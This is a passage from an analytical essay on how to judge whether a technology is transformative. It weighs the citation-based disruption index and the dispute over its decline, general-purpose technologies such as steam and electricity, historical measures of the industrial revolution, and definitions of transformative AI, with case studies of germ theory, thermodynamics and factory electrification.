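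Prize committees and panels of specialists can judge breakthroughs, but they are slow and consider a tiny fraction of research. Researchers who want to compare millions of papers use citations. A citation count shows how much attention a paper received, but not whether it replaced earlier work or built on it. Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith designed the disruption index to make this distinction for patents, and other researchers soon applied it to scientific papers.

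The index sorts later papers into three groups. Let *a* be the number that cite the work but none of its references, *b* the number that cite both the work and at least one of its references, and *c* the number that cite at least one of its references but not the work itself. Then:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Suppose that 60 later papers cite only the work, 20 cite it together with its references, and 20 cite only the references. The index is (60 − 20) / (60 + 20 + 20), or 0.4. It ranges from 1, when every later paper cites the work but none of its references, to −1, when every later paper cites both. Watson and Crick's paper on DNA scores 0.62 over its first five years, because biologists who cited it no longer needed the earlier, mistaken models. Walter Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham's 1965 paper on calculating the behaviour of electrons, which also led to a Nobel Prize, scores −0.22. It made the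 theorems it relied on more useful, and physicists kept citing them.

The index can also give a high score to a research tool. *China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) notes that the patent for the polymerase chain reaction, which copies a stretch of DNA millions of times, scores the maximum of 1, while Amazon's patent for one-click buying scores much lower. Far more people have knowingly used one-click buying, so an everyday-life test might well reverse the ranking.

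In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk applied the index to about 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. The average score of social science papers fell from 0.52 in 1945 to 0.04 in 2010, and in the physical sciences it fell from 0.36 to zero. Patents for drugs and medical inventions fell from 0.38 in 1980 to 0.03 in 2010. The number of highly disruptive papers hardly changed, so they became a smaller share of a much larger literature. INSEAD, the business school where Park works, says more than 300 media outlets reported the study, and its findings reached hearings in Congress.

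The study's critics think that much of this decline came from faulty records. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found about 970,000 papers and 142,000 patents with a score of exactly 1. A bug in the plotting software had left them out of the study's histograms, but they still counted towards its averages. Most of the top-scoring works the critics could check had no recorded references. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can cite them, so *b* and *c* are both zero. The index is then *a*/*a*, which equals 1 once anyone cites the paper. In random samples of 100 such papers and 100 such patents, the critics found that 93 papers and 98 patents did have references in the original documents.

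A few bad records can move an average a long way when most papers score close to zero. Suppose 30% of one year's papers wrongly score 1 and the rest average 0.02. The average for the year is about 0.31. If better record-keeping later cuts the bad records to 3%, the average falls to about 0.05, even though the science hasn't changed. When Holst and colleagues removed every paper that scored 1, the decline for papers almost disappeared. The decline for patents became much smaller.

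Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, reply that some important works do cite nothing, including Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on quantum entanglement. They also fault the critics' data. The study's main database, Web of Science, isn't open to everyone, so the critics relied partly on a free one. Park and colleagues estimate that about a fifth of the works in the free database are not research. They found editorials, obituaries, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books. Of the 100 papers the critics checked by hand, 48 were also in Web of Science, and 45 of those had their references properly recorded there.

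This weakens the hand check as evidence about the original study. But the critics also found the top-scoring papers in the study's own data, and removing them had much the same effect. Removing every paper with a perfect score is crude, since it also discards any real breakthroughs among them.

Park and colleagues' best argument is that some decline remains when they follow the critics' advice. They left out all papers without references and still found that disruptiveness fell by 15.5 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also used the critics' own statistical model, which adjusts separately for works without references, and found that a paper's expected score fell by 0.082. They point out that this drop is close to the difference between the scores of an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131).

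A fall of 0.082 is still much smaller than the falls the 2023 study reported, which were 0.48 in the social sciences and 0.36 in the physical sciences. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the adjusted one also allows for other changes in how scientists cite. But it seems likely that the decline is real and that the original averages greatly exaggerated it. Nature published the critique and the reply on the same day in August 2026. The 2024 version of the critique called the artefacts the "hidden drivers" of the decline, but they "can partially drive" it in the published title, as given in an announcement by VUB, the critics' university in Brussels. Vincent Ginis, who led the critics' work, still says in the announcement that almost the entire decline disappears.

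Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024) argue in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* that the index falls over time simply because scientists publish more. In the example above, suppose a hundred more papers cite the work's references but not the work itself. That raises *c* from 20 to 120 and halves the index to 0.2, even though the papers that cite the work haven't changed. According to The Economist, a later analysis by Petersen and colleagues suggested that disruptiveness might even have risen between 2005 and 2015.

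Defenders of the claim that disruptiveness has declined can point to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which lists 105 other studies, most of them reporting a fall. Its co-authors include Park, Leahey and Funk, and they searched for studies that cited earlier work on the index, including the 2023 paper. At least twenty of the studies use the same database, so they are not fully independent of one another. The studies that don't use citations are more persuasive. One examined the wording of American patents and found that their disruptive potential had fallen by 2010 to about a quarter of its peak. Some results run the other way, including a rise in the disruptiveness of AI research after 2014.

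### Whether the index measures breakthroughs at all

Nobel-winning papers average only 0.131 on the disruption index, which runs up to 1, so the index may not be very good at finding breakthroughs. Zhou, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested this in *Towards a framework for evaluating scientific disruption indices*, using 10.7 million papers, including 63 connected with Nobel Prizes and 247 that the journal Science had featured among its breakthroughs of the year. A randomly chosen Nobel paper has a higher disruption score than another randomly chosen paper 53% of the time, barely better than chance, but it has more citations 99.9% of the time. The papers featured by Science do worse than chance on disruption, with the higher score only 25% of the time.

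The comparison is a little unfair to the index. Prizes attract citations, and some prize-winning papers, like Kohn and Sham's, built on earlier work instead of replacing it. Zhou and colleagues accept that winning a prize isn't the same as being disruptive. But a measure of breakthroughs that gives so many of them such low scores needs other evidence in its favour.

Larrègue and Gingras think the index detects only a change in what people cite. A paper cited by three later papers, two of which don't cite its references, scores 0.33, but that wouldn't make it revolutionary. In the country data they examined, Iraq and Nigeria had the highest shares of papers with a positive score, at 57.5% and 56%, compared with 26.9% for China. Their scientists are unlikely to produce breakthroughs at twice China's rate, so the index is probably measuring something else. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that scientists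 in small or poorly funded systems may have different citation habits, or may replace international references with local ones.

Small changes to the formula can reverse a finding. An influential 2019 study concluded that small teams disrupt science while large teams develop existing ideas. *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026) attributes this result to the longer reference lists of large teams. It compares a paper with one reference at a time and averages the scores, and by this measure larger teams are more disruptive. *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026) argues that scores on the new measure rise as reference lists get longer, and that the original pattern holds among papers with equally long lists. Zhou and colleagues found that scores on both measures vary with the length of the list, in opposite directions, and that the new one rates review articles,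 which summarise other people's research, as more disruptive than original research.

For a single technology, asking specialists what it lets them do that they couldn't do before is probably more reliable than any of these formulas. A radio astronomer can explain what radio telescopes added to astronomy without counting citations. Comparing whole decades this way is much harder, so the evidence that science has become less revolutionary is weaker than the evidence that a particular instrument changed it.

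### What use are Maxwell's equations?

In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell worked out equations that describe how electric and magnetic fields behave, and concluded from them that light is an electromagnetic wave. Few discoveries in physics are more important. Muehlhauser uses the equations to explain why he measures technological power by the capacity to make war rather than by knowledge. He points out that learning them hardly helps anyone achieve their goals until somebody builds something with them. In 1870, for example, mastering the equations would not have helped a student send a message any faster.

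One reply is that knowledge is worth having for its own sake. Darwin's theory of evolution gave people very little new power at first, but it changed what many of them believed about where human beings came from. Governments pay for gravitational-wave detectors without expecting them to make life more comfortable. This is a good answer to the view that useless knowledge has no value, but it works less well for discoveries that only specialists understand. Most people have never seen Maxwell's equations, and their beliefs about the world would be much the same if he had never published them.

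The other reply is that later technologies come from science. Heinrich Hertz produced radio waves in the late 1880s while testing Maxwell's theory, and Guglielmo Marconi was sending messages with them within a decade. The National Science Board similarly credits the discoveries of Einstein, Townes and the geneticist Barbara McClintock with opening the way to new technologies and shaping the quality of people's lives. Discoveries can take much longer to become useful than radio waves did, but a society that funded only what was already useful would presumably not have had radio.

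Not every electrical invention supports this reply. Faraday made a crude electric motor ten years before Maxwell was born, and inventors improved it for decades without the equations. Radio does support the reply, but if Maxwell's equations matter because they led to radio, then they matter because of the difference radio made to people's lives. The science test becomes the everyday-life test applied over a longer period. To keep the two tests separate, a defender has to say that the equations would have been transformative even if nobody had ever built a radio. That is a reasonable claim about physics, but it is probably not what most people mean when they call a technology transformative.

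## The view that the scale of change in society is the test

Radio changed how people heard the news and how ships called for help, but few people would say it changed society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The scale test requires a change of about that size, so it rules out most of the inventions that Gordon and Edgerton discuss and nearly all scientific discoveries.

### Technologies that nearly every industry uses

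An invention that serves one industry is unlikely to change a whole society, so the best candidates are technologies used almost everywhere. Economists call them general-purpose technologies. In 1995 Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg identified three properties of these technologies, which Jovanovic and Rousseau restate in a chapter comparing electricity with computers. The technology spreads to most sectors of the economy. It keeps improving, which lowers its users' costs. It also makes it easier for those users to invent new products and processes. House paint is used nearly everywhere and has improved a good deal, but it isn't a general-purpose technology because it doesn't help its users invent much.

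Electricity easily meets all three conditions. Almost every sector depends on it, the cost of generating it fell for decades, and it made possible inventions from the vacuum cleaner to the internet. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey imagine a world without electricity in which people use whatever alternatives current knowledge allows. People there would have no substitute for the computer, though they could replace the telephone with semaphore and a fast postal service.

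Steam, one of the standard examples of a general-purpose technology, is a less obvious case. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, reports that the engines in use before James Watt burned about 30 pounds of coal to supply one horsepower for an hour. Watt's engine, patented in 1769, needed 12.5 pounds. High-pressure engines cut this to 5 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth century and to 2 pounds by the early twentieth. Steam also led to further inventions, above all the railway. But it spread slowly. Steam did not supply as much power as water in Britain until 1830. In 1870, a century after Watt's patent, mining and cotton still used almost half of all steam power, while farms and services other than transport hardly used it.

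The economic historian Alexander Field doubts that the category is useful. He notes that the cotton gin had a single purpose but arguably large effects on productivity, while the felt-tipped pen has many purposes but is only slightly better than earlier pens. Bekar and colleagues reply that the pen has many close substitutes, and that having none is one of the six characteristics on their own, longer list. This answers the point about the pen, but they largely agree with Field about the cotton gin, since they accept that inventions outside the category can have some of the same effects.

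Field also complains that economists credit the dynamo with making commercial electricity possible when the steam turbine mattered more. Bekar and colleagues answer that the general-purpose technology is the whole evolving body of knowledge about generating and distributing electricity, not any single machine. That seems right, but a body of knowledge has no clear boundaries, and people disagree about where to set them. Some scholars recognise only two or three general-purpose technologies since the industrial revolution. Bekar and colleagues include the three-masted sailing ship. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists steam engines alongside the factory system and the discipline of chemical engineering.

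Patent records haven't settled the argument. Petra Moser and Tom Nicholas examined patents held by American companies in the 1920s and concluded that electricity was not a general-purpose technology. Maryann Feldman and Ji Woong Yoon later concluded that a gene-splicing technique had the characteristics of one. Electricity had many uses, so patents are probably a poor guide to whether a technology is general-purpose.

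A bigger problem for the scale test is that a technology can have all three properties without changing society much. Bekar and colleagues leave economic effects out of their definition so that economists can study those effects instead of assuming them. Their example is the laser, which astronomers, hospitals and shops all use. Many later inventions depend on the laser, but it fitted so well into the existing economy that it caused no great upheaval.

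The effects of the classic examples can also look modest when measured. In *Can general purpose technology theory explain economic growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) compared manufacturing in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan in the early twentieth century and found no general boost to productivity from the spread of electric power.

Crafts estimated steam's contribution by the method Fogel used for railways. A horsepower of steam cost £7.9 a year in 1870 and £4.0 in 1910, both in 1900 prices. Britain had about 9.66 million steam horsepower in 1910, so the fall in cost saved it about £37.7 million that year, or 1.84% of GDP. Spread over four decades, that is roughly 0.05% a year. Railways and investment in new engines added to steam's contribution. Computers, software and telecommunications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to American labour productivity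 growth between 1974 and 1990, when economists wondered why computers were doing so little for productivity. Steam never added that much to British labour productivity growth.

Crafts doesn't count indirect benefits, such as the gains from concentrating factories in large towns, and he thinks these may have been much more important after 1850. Even so, his figures make it hard to argue that steam engines alone produced the industrial revolution, because British productivity grew slowly during it and steam contributed little to that growth.

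How long a technology raises productivity growth matters, as well as by how much. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, use the light bulb as an example of an invention that raises productivity once. If an invention makes workers 10% more productive and takes twenty years to reach all of them, productivity growth will be about half a percentage point a year higher for those twenty years. Growth will then fall back to its old rate, although workers will keep the 10% gain. General-purpose technologies such as the dynamo and research tools such as the microscope raise growth for longer because they prompt further inventions.

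An article published by the IMF (2025) says that AI is probably a general-purpose technology and is also a new method of invention. It concludes that we may be living through a fourth industrial revolution "as groundbreaking as those that came before". The earlier revolutions differed in scale, so the comparison could imply a larger or smaller change.

### Six measures of the industrial revolution

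To find out how large the first industrial revolution was, Muehlhauser listed the aspects of human life that seemed most fundamental and looked for measures of them that went back to about 1000 BCE. He settled on life expectancy, GDP per person, extreme poverty, energy use, the capacity to make war and the share of people living in democracies.

Life expectancy, Muehlhauser's measure of health, rose by about 36 years. He chose GDP per person because it reflects what people can buy and what their societies can spend on schools and hospitals. The economist Brad DeLong estimates that world GDP per person, in 1990 dollars adjusted for the cost of living, stayed between about $90 and $200 from ancient times until 1800, then rose to $300 by 1850, $679 by 1900 and $6,539 by 2000. Muehlhauser added extreme poverty because an extra $500 does far more for someone living on $2 a day than for someone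 living on $50,000 a year. Almost everyone lived in extreme poverty for nearly all of history.

The remaining measures concern what people are able to do. Energy use includes food, fuel and raw materials, and Muehlhauser chose it because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more energy. The capacity to make war is a stranger choice, but he reasons that a society that can fly bombs to the other side of the world in hours can also send passengers and goods there. The scores for war-making come from the historian Ian Morris, who drew partly on the rules of war games. Morris gives the West 250 points in 2000 and no army before 1600 as much as 0.2. Democracy stands for political freedom, and fewer than 1% of people lived in a democracy in 1800.

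All six measures improved sharply soon after 1800, far more than at any earlier time in recorded history. Muehlhauser notes that health, wealth and freedom could easily have risen and fallen independently of one another.

Muehlhauser returned to these charts in 2019 to explain what Open Philanthropy meant by "transformative". The Scientific Revolution of the seventeenth century barely shows on them. He also describes the second and third industrial revolutions, which people usually associate with electricity and computers, as much smaller changes than the first.

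In the century of Galileo and Newton, the Scientific Revolution changed what educated people believed about the universe, but the average person remained about as poor and short-lived as before. This is awkward for anyone who judges technologies by breakthroughs. They could reply that the Scientific Revolution helped bring about the Industrial Revolution later. The charts can't rule this out, because they show when people's lives improved but not why.

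His claim about the later industrial revolutions is less convincing. By DeLong's figures, world income per person a little more than tripled in the nineteenth century and rose nearly tenfold in the twentieth. Life expectancy more than doubled after 1900. Most of the improvement therefore came after electric power, and much of it after antibiotics. The first industrial revolution was far larger than the others only if we credit it with everything that followed from it. That is defensible, since the upturn did begin in the nineteenth century, but it makes the first revolution look larger relative to the later ones.

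The charts show how demanding the scale test is. Muehlhauser calculates that a universal cure for cancer would add only 2.83 years to life expectancy in the United States, and less in the rest of the world. That is less than a tenth of what the industrial era added, even though such a cure would spare millions of families from the disease and would probably be the most celebrated discovery in the history of medicine.

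Disasters have to be just as extreme to count. Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death killed about 9.7% of the world's population, and that the First World War and the 1918 flu together killed about 4.1%. Neither seems to have permanently changed the course of any of the six measures. He would start to worry seriously about a "reverse industrial revolution" if a catastrophe killed 15% of humanity, though he admits the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. A worldwide dictatorship might have the same effect with far fewer deaths.

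### What the measures leave out

Muehlhauser put happiness first on his list of what matters, but he found no usable long-run data on it, or on trust, friendship and community life. He thinks happiness could have risen substantially or stayed about the same. People who live in near pre-industrial conditions today report being much less satisfied than average. But people get used to their circumstances, as medieval peasants probably did. The largest change in recorded history may therefore have done much less for happiness than for income.

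Some of the lines on the charts are also based more on educated guesses than on data. Muehlhauser drew life expectancy before 1800 as a gentle upward slope because historians think it fluctuated between 25 and 30 years. His source on democracy starts in 1800, so he set every earlier year to zero. The scores for energy and war cover only the most developed parts of the East and West.

CarwilBJ, a critic on Twitter, objected that the zero for democracy ignores the Iroquois and many other stateless societies, and called energy use and war-making "the Industrial Revolution's metrics for itself". The second criticism is fair, because a society that replaces muscles with coal will score higher on energy whether or not anyone is better off. It is a weaker criticism of life expectancy, which is not defined in terms of machines and still rises steeply.

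Political freedom is the least reliable of the six measures. Muehlhauser wanted to chart the share of people who were not enslaved, but the records were too poor, and he changed his mind more than once about what the chart would look like. Serfdom largely replaced slavery in northern Europe during the Middle Ages, while slavery may have grown in the Islamic world. The movement that eventually abolished slavery nearly everywhere began in Britain around 1800. The great improvement in this kind of freedom came either with the industrial revolution or centuries before it, depending on how one counts serfs.

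World averages also don't show who gained and when. Britain industrialised first, but its workers waited a long time for the benefits, as Gallardo Albarrán (2022) explains in *Industrialization, health and human welfare*. Between 1760 and 1850 the working year in England grew from about 2,500 hours to 3,200. Real wages fell by almost 0.3% a year until 1800. Life expectancy rose by five years between 1760 and 1800 but did not rise between 1800 and 1850. Gallardo Albarrán and Herman de Jong combined income, health, working hours and inequality into one index of welfare, which fell by about 0.3% a year before 1800 and rose by about 0.7% a year between 1800 and 1850. GDP per person rose slightly before 1800, and it overstates the improvement in welfare over the whole period.

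An extra 700 hours of work a year is more than 13 hours a week. An English labourer in 1800 could therefore have said confidently that everyday life had changed, and would have been right to doubt that it had improved. At this early stage, the industrial revolution would have been easier to detect with the everyday-life test than from world income, which had hardly changed.

The cause of the improvements is also unclear. Muehlhauser assumes it was the industrial revolution, but says this is quite plausibly wrong and certainly hard to prove. He also asks which events the phrase "industrial revolution" covers. Steam engines and cotton mills alone can't explain most of the later rise in life expectancy, which was due in large part to clean water and medicine. But if the phrase covers everything that modernised after 1760, saying that the industrial revolution caused modern life is nearly a tautology.

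The agricultural revolution is an even more awkward benchmark. Muehlhauser mostly leaves it out because the evidence is so limited. Farming eventually supported cities and armies that hunter-gatherers could not have fed, but its benefits to ordinary people are doubtful, so it would probably do poorly on several of his measures. Yet it is one of the two events that define the scale test. Anyone who uses both as benchmarks has to take "transformative" to mean a change in how civilisation works, whether or not it makes people better off.

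### Karnofsky's definitions of transformative AI

Karnofsky was deciding how a foundation should spend its money. He thought it was worth asking how large a cause's impact could possibly be, even if an impact that large was unlikely. In American policy, the largest potential gains he had considered were worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year. He compared AI's possible impact with the most significant developments in history, such as the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He says that most causes fall short in this comparison.

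His short definition of transformative AI requires AI to cause a transition at least comparable to one of those revolutions. He admitted that this left a lot to judgement, so he also wrote a detailed definition, which an AI system can meet in any of three ways.

The research route requires AI that can do everything human scientists do, without their help, in developing another technology. People must eventually regard that technology as the main driver of a transition on the scale of the industrial revolution. The work route requires AI that can do the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or that earned more than half of the world's wages. It must do them unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people. On the direct route, AI is itself the main driver of the transition, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

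The research route involves science, but it is much narrower than the science test. An AI system could open a dozen new fields and still not qualify if none of the resulting technologies changed society enough. Finding out might also take decades, since the definition depends on what people "ultimately" credit. Karnofsky stresses the word "unaided" to separate such systems from the AI of 2016. He accepts that humans and machines working together might make faster progress than machines alone.

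To qualify by the work route, AI only has to be able to do ordinary jobs, whether or not it is actually used for them. One version of this route is based on the share of jobs and the other on the share of wages, so AI can qualify under one but not the other. Suppose the world has ten workers, two programmers who earn $50,000 each and eight farm workers who earn $5,000 each. AI that can replace only the programmers covers a fifth of the jobs but 71% of the wages, so it qualifies only under the wage version. Both versions ignore unpaid work. A machine that did all the housework people do for their own families would not qualify by this route, even though it would change nearly everyone's day.

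Surveillance shows why Karnofsky wanted to judge AI directly by how much it changes society. Governments already collect more recordings and messages than their staff can review. AI that could interpret them all might greatly increase a government's control over its citizens without doing most jobs or making any discoveries. Karnofsky says that whether this would count as transformative depends on the details.

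Karnofsky also says that neither definition strictly implies the other. AI that could do most jobs at the same cost as human workers would meet the detailed definition, but it would change little if governments banned its use. AI could also meet the short definition by bringing about a new industrial revolution, yet it might never meet the detailed one if it always worked alongside human scientists and employees. He still thinks that anything meeting the detailed definition would quite likely meet the short one.

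Karnofsky suggests that AI might be transformative if it sped up scientific progress as much as the Scientific Revolution did. But the Scientific Revolution is barely visible in the six measures that Muehlhauser later charted to explain the same definition. Perhaps a similar speed-up would matter more today, because companies and laboratories can turn discoveries into products much faster than anyone could in 1700. The definition doesn't establish this claim about how science reaches the rest of society.

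### Three levels of transformation

Many people use "transformative AI" for something on the scale of electricity, which Karnofsky's definition would exclude. In *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) tried to accommodate both uses by separating "transformative" from "radically transformative" AI. In a later version, they split the "transformative" level in two, giving the following scheme.

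| Level | Kind of change | Historical example | Possible AI example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrowly transformative | Lasting change mainly in one area, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Drone swarms, mass surveillance |
| Transformative | Lasting change in most important areas of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | AI that makes decisions in many industries, or that people operate by ordinary conversation |
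| Radically transformative | Change broad and extreme enough to alter the main measures of human progress | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | AI that does most economically useful tasks |

The labels can be confusing because Karnofsky's transformative AI belongs on the bottom row. A company that calls its product transformative and a researcher who worries about transformative AI may mean changes two levels apart.

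All three levels require "practically irreversible" change, which Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define as change so difficult to undo that people are very unlikely to undo it. Governments could dismantle every nuclear warhead, but people would still know how to build one. The QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, has similarly lasted because so many typists have already learned it, even though people may be able to design a better layout.

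The keyboard also shows that a change can be permanent without being important, which is why Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone add the criteria of breadth and extremity. The change has to last even if the device disappears. Three-masted sailing ships are almost gone, but the marine insurance and trade between continents that developed alongside them remain.

Requiring permanence can exclude important things. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone leave out racial and gender bias in AI systems, arguing that humanity has made progress against such biases and can therefore reverse them. But a harm can last a lifetime before anyone reverses it, and the people affected would have good reason to call it a large change.

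The key indicator of the middle level is a widespread rise in productivity, and its leading example is electricity. But Ristuccia and Solomou looked for such a rise from electric power in five countries and did not find a general one. This suggests that productivity is an unreliable way to recognise this level, though their study covers only factories in the early twentieth century and hardly shows that electricity failed to transform anything.

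Nuclear weapons are still hard to place. In 2019 Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone listed nuclear power beside electricity. Their later version puts nuclear weapons on the lowest of three levels because of their narrow reach, but a nuclear war could reverse most of the gains on Muehlhauser's charts in a few days. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone assume in their three levels that broader changes are also more extreme, and they say they concentrated on such cases for practical reasons.

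They also caution that society may not move through the levels one at a time. Steam power and the domestication of plants each came before a much larger transformation, whereas nuclear weapons did not lead to one, at least not directly. A new technology might also have radical effects without smaller ones first as a warning.

It may seem unfair to expect AI to reach the top level if no single technology ever has. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reply that AI is arguably a method that produces a cluster of technologies, including computer vision, language processing and robotics. This is reasonable, but one could say the same of electricity. How hard the scale test is to pass therefore depends partly on how many inventions one counts as a single technology.

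### Whether the scale test replaces the other two

Despite its apparent breadth, the scale test mostly leaves out science, so it can't replace all the other tests. None of Muehlhauser's six measures counts what people know, so if a supporter of the science test values the theory of evolution for its own sake, nothing on the charts reflects that value.

The scale test is more closely related to the everyday-life test, because life expectancy, income and poverty all describe how people live. The scale test adds up changes in them across the whole world and sets a very high threshold. The 2019 version of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's framework also included "fundamentality", or how much a change affects the basic ways people live, work and organise themselves, which is very close to the everyday-life test. The later version keeps only breadth and extremity.

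But the scale test counts changes in power as well as in daily routines, both between countries and between governments and their citizens. A government might use AI to make itself impossible to remove while most people went on cooking, commuting and watching television much as before. An everyday-life test could easily miss this, at least for a while, but the scale test would include it if the people applying it looked at political freedom as well as income.

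Judging a technology only by the total change it makes to society leaves out information that people need. A cure for cancer and a cheap washing machine would both fail the scale test, as would almost every project that a health ministry or research council will consider. The test suits a foundation looking for the few developments that might transform society, but it is little help in choosing among the rest.

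It is also impossible to work out how much pumps, pipes and the germ theory of disease each contributed to the 36 extra years of life, because each would have saved far fewer lives without the others. Towns needed pumps and pipes to deliver clean water, and knowledge of germs gave them a reason to filter and chlorinate it.

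## How scientific breakthroughs reach ordinary life

When towns began to filter and chlorinate their water, a scientific discovery reached people who had never heard of it. If breakthroughs reliably change everyday life in the end, the science test can predict the result of the everyday-life test, and current discoveries can help predict how people will live in 2060. If only some breakthroughs do, the two tests measure different things. Germ theory, the steam engine and factory electricity are well-documented cases, and science played a different part in each.

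### Germ theory before antibiotics

In 1840 the German doctor Jacob Henle argued that living organisms cause infectious disease. Most of his colleagues thought he was defending an obsolete idea. The theory began to gain support after 1865, when Louis Pasteur was studying a silkworm disease. In 1882 Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes tuberculosis, which people had believed to be hereditary. Between 1880 and 1900 researchers found about one disease-causing organism a year. Mokyr (2000), in *Why was there more Work for Mother?*, reports that most doctors accepted germ theory by 1890 and that households had accepted it by 1914. He credits it with sharp falls in infectious disease decades before antibiotics came into general use after the Second World War.

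Mokyr, an economic historian, uses a simple model to explain why a discovery does nothing by itself. Let *A* be how well the best science of the day explains how, say, boiling milk affects health, from 0 if nobody suspects an effect to 1 if scientists understand it fully. Let *ε* be how far a particular household lags behind that science. The household acts on the difference, *A* − *ε*.

Suppose *A* is 0.3 and a family lags *A* by 0.1, so it acts on 0.2. Then a discovery raises *A* to 0.8, but the family hasn't heard about it, so its lag grows to 0.6. The family still acts on 0.2, so its milk is no safer than before.

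Closing the gap between scientific knowledge and household practice took a great deal of persuasion. An association of British ladies began its work before germ theory was respectable and gave out a million and a half tracts on health and childcare between 1857 and 1881. By 1911 most English schoolgirls were taking classes in domestic subjects. Health visitors called on working-class mothers so often that, in one story, a woman told a visitor she was the fifth to call that morning. Advertisers frightened people into buying soap and disinfectant. Many of these products had been on sale before 1875, but germ theory gave people a new reason to want them.

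Some households probably cleaned more than their health required. In Mokyr's model, this happens when *A* − *ε* rises above 1, and it is part of his explanation for why housework hours did not fall. Other families, or their advisers, mixed the new theory with the old one. Household manuals still contained warnings about "sewer gas" in the 1920s.

Germ theory also set back the study of scurvy. Doctors had noticed in the mid-eighteenth century which foods prevented it, but after germ theory was accepted, researchers spent decades looking for a microbe. It became clear only after 1907 that some diseases come from a poor diet, and chemists did not isolate the missing vitamin until around 1930.

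Scholars disagree about how much of the improvement in health was due to germ theory. John Snow had shown in the 1850s that water carries cholera, though he didn't know what in the water caused it. Florence Nightingale promoted cleanliness but rejected germ theory. The French sociologist Bruno Latour has argued that campaigners for hygiene would have achieved essentially the same results without Pasteur. Mokyr disagrees, because people who knew about germs knew where the danger was. His best example is tuberculosis. A family that believed the disease was inherited had little reason to keep a coughing relative away from the baby. But he doesn't estimate how much of the improvement came from germ theory. Mokyr and Stein, who tried to measure the effect of new medical knowledge, give much of the credit for longer lives to the people who ran households, alongside scientists, doctors and officials.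 Habits had already begun to change before germ theory, which probably made the change faster and better targeted.

### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 pumped water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, and a jet of cold water condensed it, leaving a partial vacuum. Atmospheric pressure then pushed the piston down. The engine turned only about 0.5% of the energy in its fuel into useful work, and nobody at the time knew how efficient an engine could be.

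James Watt improved the steam engine by condensing steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot. A University of Houston essay describes how he experimented with heat and discussed it with the chemist Joseph Black. But there was still no general theory of how engines turned heat into work. According to Science News, manufacturers and mine owners were already using steam widely by 1796, when the French engineer Sadi Carnot was born.

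Carnot wanted to make steam engines more efficient. In 1824 he published a treatise arguing that an engine does work because heat passes from something hot to something colder, and that some of the heat is always lost. He reached this conclusion even though he misunderstood what heat was. Until then, as APS's *June 12, 1824* (2009) points out, nobody had stated the laws of thermodynamics in precise physical terms. Later physicists corrected Carnot's account of heat and turned his insight into a formula:

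maximum efficiency = 1 − (temperature of the cold side ÷ temperature of the hot side)

Both temperatures are in kelvins, which start at absolute zero. An engine with a boiler at 150°C (423 K) and a condenser at 40°C (313 K) can turn at most 26% of its heat into work, however well built it is. Engineers could now see that a hotter boiler would raise the limit.

Newcomen's steam engine depended on the discovery that the atmosphere exerts pressure, which Evangelista Torricelli, Blaise Pascal and others had established in the seventeenth century. Ferguson, a historian of technology, thinks people are unfair when they conclude that the steam engine did more for science than science did for it, though he agrees that nobody clearly understood the engine's thermodynamics until about 1860. Later, in an 1893 essay, Rudolf Diesel used Carnot's theory to propose a new engine, whose descendants now drive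 most of the world's lorries and cargo ships.

Science led technology, then technology led science, and then science led again. A supporter of the science test can call the steam engine transformative because it led to thermodynamics, but nobody could have said so with much confidence before the 1850s. By then trains were already carrying passengers all over Britain, so the change in everyday life was an earlier sign of steam's importance than the scientific breakthrough.

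### Factories with electricity and no gain

American factories first used electric motors in about 1884. Around 1900, steam engines still supplied around 80% of the power for factory machinery, according to Devine (1983). *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, citing Paul David's work, reports that electric motors then supplied less than 5% and that only 3% of homes had electric light. Electric motors' share of factory power passed 50% around the end of the First World War and reached nearly 80% by 1929.

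Productivity was also slow to respond. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes about three decades in which total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year. Over that decade, productivity rose 76% in manufacturing but only about 22% in the whole private economy.

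The design of steam-powered factories helps explain the delay. A single large engine turned long metal shafts that ran along the ceilings, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. The walls had to be strong enough to hold up the shafts. Machines stood where the shafts could reach them, often on several floors, whether or not that suited the work. A repair in one department could stop the whole plant.

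At first, most factory owners who bought electric motors used them to turn their existing shafts. One motor drove a group of machines, and the building and the work stayed as they were. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then do without the shafts, put up lighter single-story buildings, and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Materials moved faster, workers carried them less, and one department could shut down while the others kept running.

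David (1989), in *Computer And Dynamo*, a longer version of his well-known article "The Dynamo and the Computer", used this history to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. Offices had bought computers but kept their old ways of working, much as the early factories had. The comparison was good, and American productivity growth did pick up in the late 1990s. But David compared computers to a technology already known to have succeeded, and many inventions that did little in their first twenty years never did much afterwards.

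### How long the delays are

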